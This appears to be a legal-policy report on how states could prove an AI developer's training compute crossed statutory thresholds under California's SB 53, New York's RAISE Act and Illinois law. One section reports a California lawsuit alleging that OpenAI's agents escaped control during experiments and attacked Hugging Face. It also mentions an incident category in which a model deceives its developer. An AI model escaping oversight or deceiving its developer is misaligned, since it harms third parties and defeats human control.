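A good argument on the other side is that, if the probabilities are right, a judge who rules for the state in 100 such cases will be correct in about 54 of them, compared with 46 for a judge who rules for the developers. Courts do sometimes rely on statistics in this way. When the *Daubert* case about a morning-sickness drug returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the court, applying California law, wanted the plaintiffs' studies to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If the risk more than doubles, the drug is more likely than not to have caused a given injury.

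The source of the 54 percent should matter more than the number. If the expert took 40 percent utilization from other companies' runs, the evidence resembles the bus license, because it describes what usually happens. If the expert measured utilization from this developer's step times and the uncertainty comes from a few missing days, the evidence is about this run, and the objection to bare statistics is much weaker.

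*People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a recent penalty case about the marketing of mesh, shows how a California court might react to evidence of what usually happens. The trial judge penalized the company for thousands of conversations between its sales representatives and doctors, inferring that they were deceptive because the company trained its staff to deliver uniform messages. The California Court of Appeal struck out about $42 million of the penalties because the state had no evidence of what anyone said in any of those conversations. The state's own accountant admitted that he didn't know whether particular sales visits concerned mesh. The company still had to pay $302 million for its written materials, because the state could prove what they said.

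A developer would cite that ruling against an estimate based on its usual chip utilization. The comparison is imperfect because chips running similar software behave more predictably than salespeople. Even one day of step-time logs from the disputed run would also help the state answer the objection.

A case that rests on a 54 percent probability is also fragile, because lowering the assumed utilization from 40 to 38 percent puts the estimate below the threshold. The state must also prove other elements, such as the breach. If it has a 54 percent chance of being right about compute and, independently, an 80 percent chance of being right about the breach, it has only a 43 percent chance of being right about both. Courts normally consider each element separately, so the state could still win, but the low combined probability is another reason for a judge to be uneasy.

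The state's case is stronger if the developer has the logs and won't produce them. Under section 412 of California's Evidence Code, a court should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have offered stronger evidence. The weakness of the state's estimate would then count partly against the developer.

### When the logs no longer exist

No state requires a developer to keep training logs, and the five-year retention rules cover only redacted information. The original RAISE Act would have required large developers to keep documentation about their safety protocols for five years and show unredacted versions to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Even that probably wouldn't have covered scheduler logs. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's act requires a large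 developer to keep its audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but a company that denies being covered will have no audit report to keep.

A duty to keep the logs can still arise from general law once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a case about an erased school security video, a California appeals court said that litigation must be probable or likely. A subpoena about training compute or a letter threatening to sue would almost certainly trigger the duty. A developer that deletes its logs every 90 days, before anyone has asked about them, probably breaks no rule. An internal memo putting the total at 9.8 × 10^25 operations is a harder case, because it shows that the company knew it was close to the threshold but not that it expected a lawsuit.

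If the developer deletes logs after its duty to preserve them begins, judges in all three states can fine it, bar it from offering certain evidence, treat a disputed fact as proved or, in extreme cases, enter judgment against it. They can also infer that the lost records would have hurt the developer's case. New York's highest court held in *Pegasus Aviation I, Inc. v. Varig Logistica S.A.* (2015) that even negligent loss can justify that inference if the other side shows that the lost evidence was relevant.

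For the hypothetical run, the most useful sanction would be an order treating utilization as at least 40 percent. If the state has already proved the number of chips and the dates from other records, that order brings the total to 1.03 × 10^26. A general inference that the logs were "unfavorable" would help less, because the judge would still need a basis for finding that the total exceeded 10^26.

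When no sanction is available, the state must give the court a reason to accept indirect proof. The best-known precedent is *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), in which workers sued over unpaid time their employer hadn't recorded. The US Supreme Court held that workers who prove they did unpaid work can show its amount by "just and reasonable inference". The employer must then produce precise figures or show that the inference is unreasonable. Otherwise, the court can award an approximate sum.

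The analogy is attractive because a developer controls its logs as completely as the pottery company controlled its time records, but it has two weaknesses. First, federal law required the pottery company to keep its records, while no AI law requires a developer to keep its logs. Second, the Court relaxed the standard for proving the amount only after the workers had proved that they were owed something, whereas the amount of training compute determines whether the developer owes anything.

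California courts make the same distinction. In *Sargon*, the California Supreme Court quoted a rule that damages can be approximate once the fact of damage is certain, especially if the defendant's wrongdoing made them hard to prove. Another California court let the state use television ratings and newspaper circulation to count a tax preparer's violations, but the state had already proved that the advertisements were misleading. In the mesh case, the state's accountant left out periods for which the company had no data, so the count was probably too low. That mattered little because the state still had more than 200,000 violations, but a similarly cautious estimate of training compute could fall below the threshold even if the developer had crossed it.

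A later wage case, *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), is a closer match because an estimate helped to decide who had crossed a legal threshold. Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on protective gear, but they were entitled to overtime only if that time took them past 40 hours a week. The company had no records of the time, so an expert used 744 videotaped observations to calculate averages of about 18 and 21 minutes a day for two groups of workers. The US Supreme Court allowed the workers to use those averages. But the Court again relied on the employer's duty to keep records, so a state would have to persuade a court to extend the reasoning to a company with no such duty.

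*Holland v. United States* (1954) doesn't depend on missing records in the same way. The government prosecuted a married couple for tax evasion without direct proof of their unreported income. It calculated how much their wealth had grown, added their spending, and compared the total with their declared income. The Supreme Court accepted the method even though the government had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. It required prosecutors to establish the couple's starting wealth with reasonable certainty, investigate plausible innocent explanations, and either present evidence of a likely source of the income or rule out nontaxable sources.

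A state could use the same approach for training compute. It would start with the 219 million GPU-hours on the developer's annual bill, subtract the 147 million that went to customers, experiments and other models, and attribute the remaining 72 million to the disputed run. If the developer said that some of those hours were preliminary tests, the state would have to check that claim. A state that followed *Holland*'s safeguards would be far more convincing than one that multiplied the billed hours by 40 percent.

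The comparison with tax cases fails when the estimate is close to the threshold. Prosecutors in a tax case can often overstate income by a fifth and still be right that the defendant hid a substantial amount. But if an expert's estimate of 1.03 × 10^26 operations is even 4 percent too high, the expert is wrong about whether the law applies. *Holland* would therefore be much more useful for an estimate of 3 × 10^26.

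### Did the developer have fair notice?

A developer can accept every number and argue that it couldn't have known how to add them up. Constitutional due process requires a law to give fair warning of what it punishes. This defense fits the hypothetical model well because SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, and the model's total is 9.4 × 10^25 without synthetic data and 1.02 × 10^26 with it.

In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's interpretation of its toxic waste rules but threw out the fine because the company couldn't have identified that interpretation in advance. A state court could likewise rule that synthetic data counts but decline to penalize a developer that had reasonably left it out. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), directs the Department of Technology to consider how far people can determine,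 before they begin training, whether they will be covered. The developer would argue that this shows the Legislature knew it might be difficult to tell.

The state would reply that 10^26 is a precise number and that courts expect businesses to study the laws that regulate them. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally. That requirement supports counting synthetic data but does little to show that a developer should have known to count it.

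California courts have rejected broader versions of this defense. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. Fremont Life Insurance Co.*, an insurer argued that the Unfair Competition Law gave no notice that its conduct could bring a large penalty. The California Court of Appeal (2002) upheld penalties of about $2.5 million. Johnson & Johnson's due-process challenge also failed, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The company asked the US Supreme Court to require "robust fair notice" in such cases, but the Court declined to hear the appeal on 21 February 2023, which set no precedent (SCOTUSblog, *Johnson & Johnson v. California*, 2023).

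Those companies mainly objected to the size of their penalties or the breadth of the statute. A developer that left out synthetic data would have a better chance because its complaint would be narrower, about whether the law applied to it at all. Its chance would improve further if it had written down its counting method before anyone investigated. The defense does not help a developer whose total exceeds 10^26 on every plausible reading.

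### How long does the state have to sue?

None of the three AI laws sets its own deadline for suing, so general limitation periods apply. California's is the shortest. Under section 340(b) of its Code of Civil Procedure, the state has one year to sue for a statutory penalty payable to the people of the state, and an SB 53 penalty appears to qualify.

If the charge is a missing transparency report, the year most naturally starts when the developer deploys the model. The attorney general could argue that the violation continues for as long as the report is missing, or that the year shouldn't start until the state could have discovered the breach. The second argument is doubtful because the US Supreme Court refused to delay the start of a federal limitation period in a government penalty case, *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), although that ruling doesn't bind a state court interpreting state law.

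A one-year deadline to sue is very short for a compute investigation. New York took almost 17 months to get a court order enforcing its subpoena in *Lab Worq*, and a subpoena doesn't suspend the deadline. A California attorney general would need to ask the developer early for a written agreement suspending it, and be ready to sue if the developer refused. Claims under the Unfair Competition Law have a four-year deadline.

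New York allows three years to sue under section 214(2) of its Civil Practice Law and Rules. The one-year limit in section 215(4) is for penalties that a private person can sue to collect, and the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue. Illinois allows two years for statutory penalties, but its attorney general could argue that this limit doesn't apply, because the Illinois Supreme Court held in *City of Shelbyville v. Shelbyville Restorium* (1983) that ordinary deadlines generally don't run against the government when it enforces a public right.

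### Secrecy orders and access to experts

Courts can usually protect a developer's trade secrets and still hold a fair trial, for example by letting only outside lawyers and approved experts see the records. The court can state in its final judgment that the total exceeded 10^26 operations without revealing how many parameters or tokens produced it.

The terms of access matter more to the state. The Illinois act lets a developer require its safety auditors to review materials on site and keep them from taking notes or removing copies. A developer might propose the same terms for the state's expert. On-site review would be workable, but the expert would need notes and a computer to recalculate utilization from months of logs, so the state should insist on a secure machine with analysis software.

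The developer starts with better access to expertise than the state. It employs the engineers who designed the run, and they can explain odd entries in the logs. Relatively few people have trained a model of this size, and many of them work for frontier developers, or own shares in them and are bound by confidentiality agreements. A secrecy order can further narrow the state's choice of experts if it bars them from later working for a competitor.

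But the state's expert witnesses don't need to be able to build the model. A systems engineer with experience of large clusters can check chip-hours and step times, and a university researcher can apply the formulas. In the mesh case, California's witnesses included a former head of the federal Food and Drug Administration and a forensic accountant. The judges also relied on testimony from Johnson & Johnson's employees and expert witnesses. An attorney general can likewise question the developer's engineers under oath, and they may be the best available witnesses on how the company calculated its total.

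If the two sides' experts still disagree, a California judge can appoint a neutral expert under section 730 of the Evidence Code. This would suit the dispute especially well because one person with full access to the logs could determine how many chips the run used, for how long and at what speed. The judge would then decide which of the run's operations count toward the legal threshold.

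## Can a state win without proving the number?

A trial over whether a run took 8.5 × 10^25 or 1.03 × 10^26 operations would be slow and expensive, and the state could easily lose. An attorney general will therefore look for a claim that doesn't depend on the exact total. The developer's plans, its earlier statements and New York's filing requirement can all help, but a claim based on any of them still depends on the threshold. Consumer-protection and nuisance claims can avoid the threshold, but a state that wins that way doesn't get the safety documents that the AI laws require.

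### Plans instead of results

Proving that a developer planned to cross the threshold may be enough in California and New York, where a frontier developer includes a person who "intends to use" that much computing. But AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, so a developer that stopped below the threshold would argue that it never began to train a frontier model.

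That reading makes the phrases "initiated the training" and "intends to use" nearly redundant. The developer could reply that they cover a company whose run has passed 10^26 operations but hasn't finished. That explains "initiated the training", but not "intends to use", because a company past the threshold has already used the computing. The Department of Technology's instruction to favor definitions that companies can apply before training also supports the state, because before training a company can judge only by its plans.

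The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's description of developers who "only reach the compute threshold" supports the opposite reading, because a developer that has only planned to cross the threshold hasn't reached it. But the committee was contrasting these developers with ones that also have high revenue, so the phrase shouldn't count for much. The state's reading is stronger, except in Illinois, whose act leaves out "intends to use".

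Winning this argument would help the state only for the period when the developer intended to cross the threshold, because "intends" is in the present tense. Suppose the hypothetical developer began training in March with approval for 1.2 × 10^26 operations, scaled back the run in June, and released the model in September at 9.4 × 10^25. It was a frontier developer from March to June, but by September it had not crossed the threshold and no longer intended to. The state could sue it for having no safety framework in the spring, but California's one-year deadline for that claim would probably start in June at the latest.

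Proving intent doesn't help a state with a missing transparency report, because the duty to publish one depends on the computing that actually went into the model. Even the safety framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models, so a developer that abandoned its plan would argue that it had no such model for a framework to cover.

A plan also has to contain a number, but that number is often easier to prove. If the developer reserved 25,000 chips for 120 days and expected 40 percent utilization, it intended to use 1.03 × 10^26 operations, even if its logs later showed 33 percent. The state would need to prove the utilization the planners assumed, rather than measure what the chips achieved. But if the same plan limited pretraining to 40 trillion tokens, the intended total for that stage was 8.4 × 10^25 operations, and the spare chip time was only a margin for delays.

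### What the developer has already conceded

Courts generally admit a company's published statements as evidence against it. How much a developer has conceded depends on the document.

| Document | What it concedes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework published under SB 53 | The company is a large frontier developer | Which of its models crossed the threshold |
| Transparency report published under SB 53 | That model crossed the threshold | Whether other models did |
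| Internal-risk summary sent to California | The company uses a frontier model internally | How many operations the model took |
| Disclosure statement filed in New York | The company is a large frontier developer | Which of its models crossed the threshold |
| Notice to the European Commission | The model took more than 10^25 operations | Whether it took ten times as many |
| Statement to investors | The facts stated in it | Often, which model and which operations |

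*California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the California Office of Emergency Services, quotes the duty to send internal-risk summaries, which applies only to large frontier developers. A company that sends one has in effect told a state agency that it exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds. SB 53 limits access to the summaries to officials with a specific need, so an attorney general should expect to explain why the investigation requires them.

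None of these documents is conclusive. A company can explain that it was unsure of its total and filed to be safe, and a court might well sympathize, since otherwise companies that filed out of caution would be worse off than those that filed nothing. A transparency report can also be hard to recognize. SB 53 lets a developer put the required contents in a system card, a general description of a new model, and developers can publish system cards for models of any size, so a developer that publishes a card without mentioning the law hasn't admitted anything about compute.

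Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The hypothetical developer would have met that threshold about an eighth of the way through pretraining. The notice alone would therefore prove little about whether it crossed 10^26, but a forecast of the final total in the notice would be good evidence of intent. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the EU act allows the Commission to share information with third countries under confidentiality agreements, though it would be simpler for a state to subpoena the developer's copy.

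Statements to investors vary more in how much they help prove the case. An announcement that training took 2 × 10^26 operations would nearly settle whether the developer crossed the threshold. A claim that the new model used ten times as much compute as the last one helps only if the state knows the earlier model's total.

Once the state has sued in California, it can serve a request for admission, which is a written demand that the company admit or deny a stated fact. An admission binds the company on that fact for the case, and a company that denies the fact without good reason may have to pay what the state spends proving it. A developer near the threshold would deny its total training compute. The request is more useful for the inputs to that total, such as 350 billion active parameters or 25,000 chips, which the developer can't credibly deny.

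### New York's daily penalty

Under section 1428 of the RAISE Act, the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can, after a hearing, fine a developer $1,000 a day for leaving false information in a disclosure statement or for not filing one. A developer fined for a full year would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid share of the cost of administering the act.

Anyone can check whether a company has filed, but whether it had to file still depends on the threshold. Charging a company with filing false information wouldn't avoid the problem, because the New York State Senate's text lists names, addresses, owners and contacts for the filing, but no compute figure. The office can require more information, but a company that denies being covered won't fill in the form.

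The duty to file concerns a "frontier model", but the penalty concerns a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The most sensible reading is a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, because the penalty is for failing to file "as required by this section". A company could argue that "large" must mean some unspecified size above 10^26 operations, but a court would probably reject that argument because it would make the penalty useless. No plausible reading covers a model below the threshold, because a large frontier model must at least be a frontier model.

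The hearing might still help the attorney general later. In *Ryan v. New York Telephone Co.* (1984), New York's highest court held that an administrative judge's finding of misconduct barred a fired worker from disputing it again in court. By analogy, a final finding that a company is a large frontier developer might bar the company from disputing that status in a suit for the much larger civil penalties. The developer would cite *Gilberg v. Barbieri* (1981), in which the same court refused to let a minor harassment conviction decide a $250,000 assault suit, partly because the defendant had had little reason to fight the minor charge hard. Because the finding could carry over to the later suit, a well-advised developer would fight the daily fine as hard as it would fight the larger penalties.

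### California's suit against OpenAI

General consumer-protection law applies to a business whatever the size of its models. *People v. Hyundai*, the California Attorney General's complaint against the carmakers Hyundai and Kia, cites the sections of the Unfair Competition Law that let the office sue "any person" who breaks it.

The office used the same law against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves safeguards off its models during experiments and training, assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

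The state claims that this conduct was unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also seeks restitution and a penalty of $2,500 per violation against each defendant found responsible, according to Smalley. The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

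OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out. It also told Boone that it had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

The state doesn't appear to have pleaded SB 53 as a separate claim, since the caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. The California Attorney General has cited specialized statutes in the captions of other complaints. *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025), against Sling TV, cites the state's privacy act beside the Unfair Competition Law. *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, against the Gatalog Foundation, likewise cites two specific Civil Code sections.

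The OpenAI complaint's opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53 either, and *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Smalley and Lecher, 2026) doesn't report a claim under it. The caption doesn't settle whether the state is relying on SB 53, because a business can break the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law, and the state's detailed claims could cite SB 53 as that other law.

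Doubt about whether SB 53 covers OpenAI is unlikely to explain the omission, since the company is one of the few publicly known frontier developers. The attack did not fit the law's reporting duty well. A state emergency official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. The official was referring to the definition of a critical safety incident, not the compute threshold. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm at least as serious as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and they thought that condition would be the hardest to meet.

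SB 53 also penalizes a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but those policies may not be part of the published framework. The state uses the allegation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

Other states have also relied on general law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June complaint that combines deceptive-practices, negligence and nuisance claims and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight more states announced separate but coordinated suits on 14 October.

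A nuisance claim depends on how dangerous a model is rather than how many operations were used to train it. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead hazards in older homes because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. By analogy, what OpenAI knew about its models matters far more than how much computing it used to train them. Nuisance is therefore a poor route against the hypothetical developer, because it has caused no incident and an unpublished report isn't a nuisance in itself.

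### When a false figure is deceptive

A consumer-protection case against the hypothetical developer would probably have to be about what it told people. Suppose it announces that its model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and falls outside SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general would have to show that the announcement was likely to deceive its audience, but not that anyone relied on it or lost money. Most chatbot users have no view about operation counts, but a hospital or bank might choose a supplier partly because its model fell outside a law on catastrophic risk.

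The company's claim to be outside SB 53 is false only if the law covers the company, so the state would again have to prove that the model crossed the compute threshold. The company's announced compute figure is much easier to disprove. If the logs record 8.4 × 10^25 operations for pretraining alone, the true total is at least 68 percent higher than the company announced. The state can prove that the figure was false without deciding whether synthetic data counts, even if the model is below the threshold.

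The state could also challenge a company's statement of belief. If the company says it believes its model is below the threshold, but its executives have accepted an internal estimate of 1.1 × 10^26, it has misrepresented its belief even if the estimate is wrong.

The three California laws treat honest mistakes differently. SB 53's good-faith exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable, so a sincere but careless count wouldn't qualify. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception, although a judge considers willfulness when setting the penalty. The False Advertising Law, which California also invoked against Hyundai, falls in between because it requires that the business knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that its statement was misleading.

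Suppose the company announces a figure of 9.4 × 10^25 operations because its lawyers advised it to leave out synthetic data. If it explains what it counted, the statement probably isn't misleading under any of these laws. If it gives only the figure and a court later decides that synthetic data counts, a good-faith exception like SB 53's would probably protect the company. It might still be liable under the Unfair Competition Law, but the judge would have little reason to impose a large penalty.

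The company could argue that SB 53's exception should also protect it under the general law. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the Legislature has specifically permitted. But the company's argument is weak because SB 53's exception limits only the act's own ban, and the act preserves remedies under other laws.

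Penalties for deception could exceed SB 53's $1 million cap if a court found more than 400 violations at $2,500 each. The number would depend on whether the court counted one announcement as a single violation or as one for each customer who received it.

### The documents a consumer case cannot obtain

A judge who finds that a company lied about its compute can order it to stop making the false claim, correct it and pay penalties. The state can't use that finding to demand a safety framework, a transparency report, internal-risk summaries or Illinois's annual audit, because those duties come from the AI laws, which apply only to companies that meet their definitions.

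The state could argue that withholding a report breaks SB 53 and is therefore "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. Under that law, a court could order the company to publish the report, and the state would have four years to sue and could seek penalties from frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. But the state would still have to prove that SB 53 applies. It could instead argue that withholding the report is "unfair" even for a model at 9.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The Legislature's findings would weaken that argument, because they describe SB 53 as avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier.

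A settlement is the most realistic way to get these documents from a company that disputes that the law covers it. A developer facing a strong deception claim might agree to publish a framework and file reports regardless of how much compute it used, and a court could enforce the agreement. The terms would bind only that developer, so the state would have to negotiate again with the next one.

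## What rule changes would make coverage easier to prove?

A state has to change its rules to make coverage easier to prove against every developer, not just one that agrees to settle. California, New York and Illinois have each started work that could help, but most of the duties they now impose begin only after a developer has crossed the threshold, so they do little about a developer that says it hasn't.

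### What the states have under way

Section 22757.14 of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of interested parties. It must also aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

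*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned in 2024, explains that those last aims can conflict. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but outsiders may need to monitor its computers to check the figure. Outsiders can repeat a test of a model's dangerous abilities, but only once the model exists.

The California Department of Technology took public comments on all three definitions until 1 June 2026, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A State of California tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as of August 2026. The department's recommendations must align with a federal definition where that fits SB 53's purposes, so Congress could influence California's wording without preempting the law.

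*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims. So far, California trusts companies' claims about whether the law covers them without verifying those claims.

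New York can move faster because section 1429 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the rewritten RAISE Act, lets the new state office adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. Section 1428 lets the office decide what information a disclosure statement must contain. The office could therefore ask every registering company to report the compute total for each of its models, which would help when a covered developer releases a second, smaller model.

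A rule requiring companies below the threshold to report would be legally riskier. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's indoor smoking rules because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. By analogy, the office would face less legal risk if it only explained how to count training compute, such as whether to include synthetic data.

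The office is very new. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the office opened registration on 10 November without naming any company the law covers. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It is unclear whether the office has proposed any rule on counting.

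A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would give regulators more authority to scrutinize model development and would require independent, state-licensed audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Auditors could check compute counts, but that would help when a developer's coverage is disputed only if companies near the threshold also had to hire auditors.

Illinois has the same gap. Its large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), they must also send the attorney general a redacted copy of the audit report. An auditor might notice that a covered developer had released a model without a transparency report, but a company that claims to be below the threshold will have no auditor.

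Extending audits to such companies would be politically difficult. California legislators added outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed them, and New York's legislators also dropped theirs, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The California audits would not have started until 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

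Letting companies decide whether a rule covers them has caused problems before. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "null compliance", citing a study of New York City's requirement that employers who use automated hiring tools have bias audits. In that study, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their software, the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

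### What each change would do in a lawsuit

None of the three state laws contains any of the following changes in this form. The changes differ mainly in what the attorney general would still have to prove.

| Change | What the state would have to prove | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Signed compute statements above a lower threshold | That the model crossed the lower threshold, or that the signed figure was false | Paperwork for companies behind the frontier |
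| Mandatory training logs | The true total, but with the logs or a sanction for losing them | Security and storage |
| Presumption of coverage | The company's total chip use or spending | Wrong about many companies |
| Supplier reports | The true total, with an independent check on chip use | Customers' confidentiality |
| Designation by a regulator | That the company ignored a valid designation | Too much discretion |
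| Company spending test | The company's spending | Misses small developers and catches harmless large ones |

**Signed compute statements.** A state could require every company that trained a foundation model with more than 5 × 10^25 operations to sign and file its total, with separate figures for pretraining, post-training and synthetic data. The hypothetical developer would clearly have to file. Once the state had proved that 25,000 chips worked on the model for 120 days, the run would total 5.1 × 10^25 operations even at 20 percent utilization, the bottom of the usual range.

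If the developer filed honestly, the only question left would be whether the law counts synthetic data. If it certified 6 × 10^25 operations and the logs showed 8.4 × 10^25, the state could sue over the false figure without proving that the model had crossed 10^26.

This is probably the least burdensome change for developers. A company that sells a model of this size in Europe should already have an estimate, and a total doesn't reveal how many parameters or tokens produced it. Requiring the statement would compel speech, which can raise a First Amendment problem. But according to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden isn't excessive. An operation count seems to qualify if the form specifies what to include.

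A lower threshold would create its own borderline cases, such as a model trained with 4.9 × 10^25 operations. Those disputes would matter less, because they would only affect whether a developer had to file a form. The stronger objection is that a lower threshold could burden smaller companies behind the frontier, contrary to an aim stated in SB 53's findings. A legislature could answer that objection by keeping the $500 million revenue threshold.

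A rule requiring developers to keep training logs would fix the main weakness in the state's analogy with *Mt. Clemens Pottery*, where federal law had required the employer to keep the missing time records. A developer that deleted its logs would have broken a legal duty, and a court would have a much better reason to accept an estimate of the training compute instead. The rule would have to start well below 10^26 operations, or the developer would argue that it was never covered.

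Storing the logs would cost very little. The hypothetical run's 4.3 billion utilization readings, at 16 bytes each, would take up about 69 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping every checkpoint would be far more expensive, and each extra copy of the weights would increase the risk of theft. A sensible rule would require developers to keep run settings, token counts, scheduler records and a list of checkpoints, but not the checkpoints themselves.

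**A presumption of coverage** would help the state most and is the hardest to design fairly. A law might presume that any developer that used more than 70 million H100-hours in a year had crossed the threshold, since a run of 10^26 operations needs about that many at 40 percent utilization. The hypothetical developer used 219 million, so it would have to prove that its model stayed below the threshold. If it had lost its logs, it would probably fail.

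A presumption that a developer is covered would help the state more if the rule's wording shifted the burden of proof to the developer. California's Evidence Code also recognizes a weaker kind of presumption, which disappears once the other side produces evidence that could support a finding in its favor. An engineer's testimony might be enough, and only a presumption that shifts the burden of proof would still help the state after such testimony.

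The US Supreme Court has allowed legislatures to presume one fact from another if there is a rational connection between them. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), it upheld a presumption that a miner with black lung disease and at least ten years in coal mines got the disease from that work. The connection between a company's total computing and its largest training run is looser. If a company used 219 million GPU-hours in total and spent 9.6 percent of them on final training runs, the share estimated for OpenAI, its largest run would be well below the threshold.

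Raising the presumption to about 730 million GPU-hours would allow for that share, but the presumption would then no longer cover the hypothetical developer. A low figure would also cover companies that use most of their chips to serve customers. They could rebut the presumption, but they would have to open their records to the state.

**Supplier reports** would give the attorney general a chip count that didn't come from the developer. The abandoned federal proposals and California's SB 1047 used versions of this approach. A state that tried again would have to work around the Stored Communications Act, because a state law can't permit a disclosure that federal law forbids. It could instead require each developer near the threshold to obtain and keep usage statements from its cloud providers. The statements would still not show which model the chips were training, and the providers' customers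 would include hospitals, banks and others with good reasons for confidentiality.

**Designation by a regulator.** The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues list some of the factors the Commission can consider, including the model's size, energy use, test scores and number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical thresholds miss.

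With a similar power, an American regulator could designate a company as covered before any breach. If the company challenged the designation in court, the regulator would normally have to show that it had followed the law and had enough evidence, which is easier than proving an exact operation count. The company could no longer claim it had no notice that the rules applied to it. But a designation would ordinarily apply only from then on, so the regulator couldn't use it to punish a company for failing to publish required documents the year before. The regulator would also need expertise that a newly staffed office may not have, and an official with a grudge could use the power against a harmless company.

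The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, could make coverage harder to prove. Section 3 would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

### Replacing the model test with a company test

Coverage would be easier to prove if the law covered companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for basing coverage on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development. Accountants already record spending, and a company knows last year's figure before it trains this year's model.

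The FRONTIER Act adds such a test to its compute threshold. To be a "large frontier developer" under the bill, a developer must have crossed the threshold and, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The July text gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", which means 260 operations, though the drafters evidently meant 10^26.

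The bill would therefore increase the penalties a state attorney general could seek without making coverage easier to prove. An attorney general who had opted in to receive federal reports could sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a report missing for 30 days could cost a developer $30 million. These penalties would apply to smaller frontier developers too. But the bill omits the words "intends to use", which help a state that can prove only what a developer planned. Its disclosure statement would include names, addresses and owners, but no compute figure. Its ban on false statements covers only knowing misstatements in transparency reports, which don't have to include compute.

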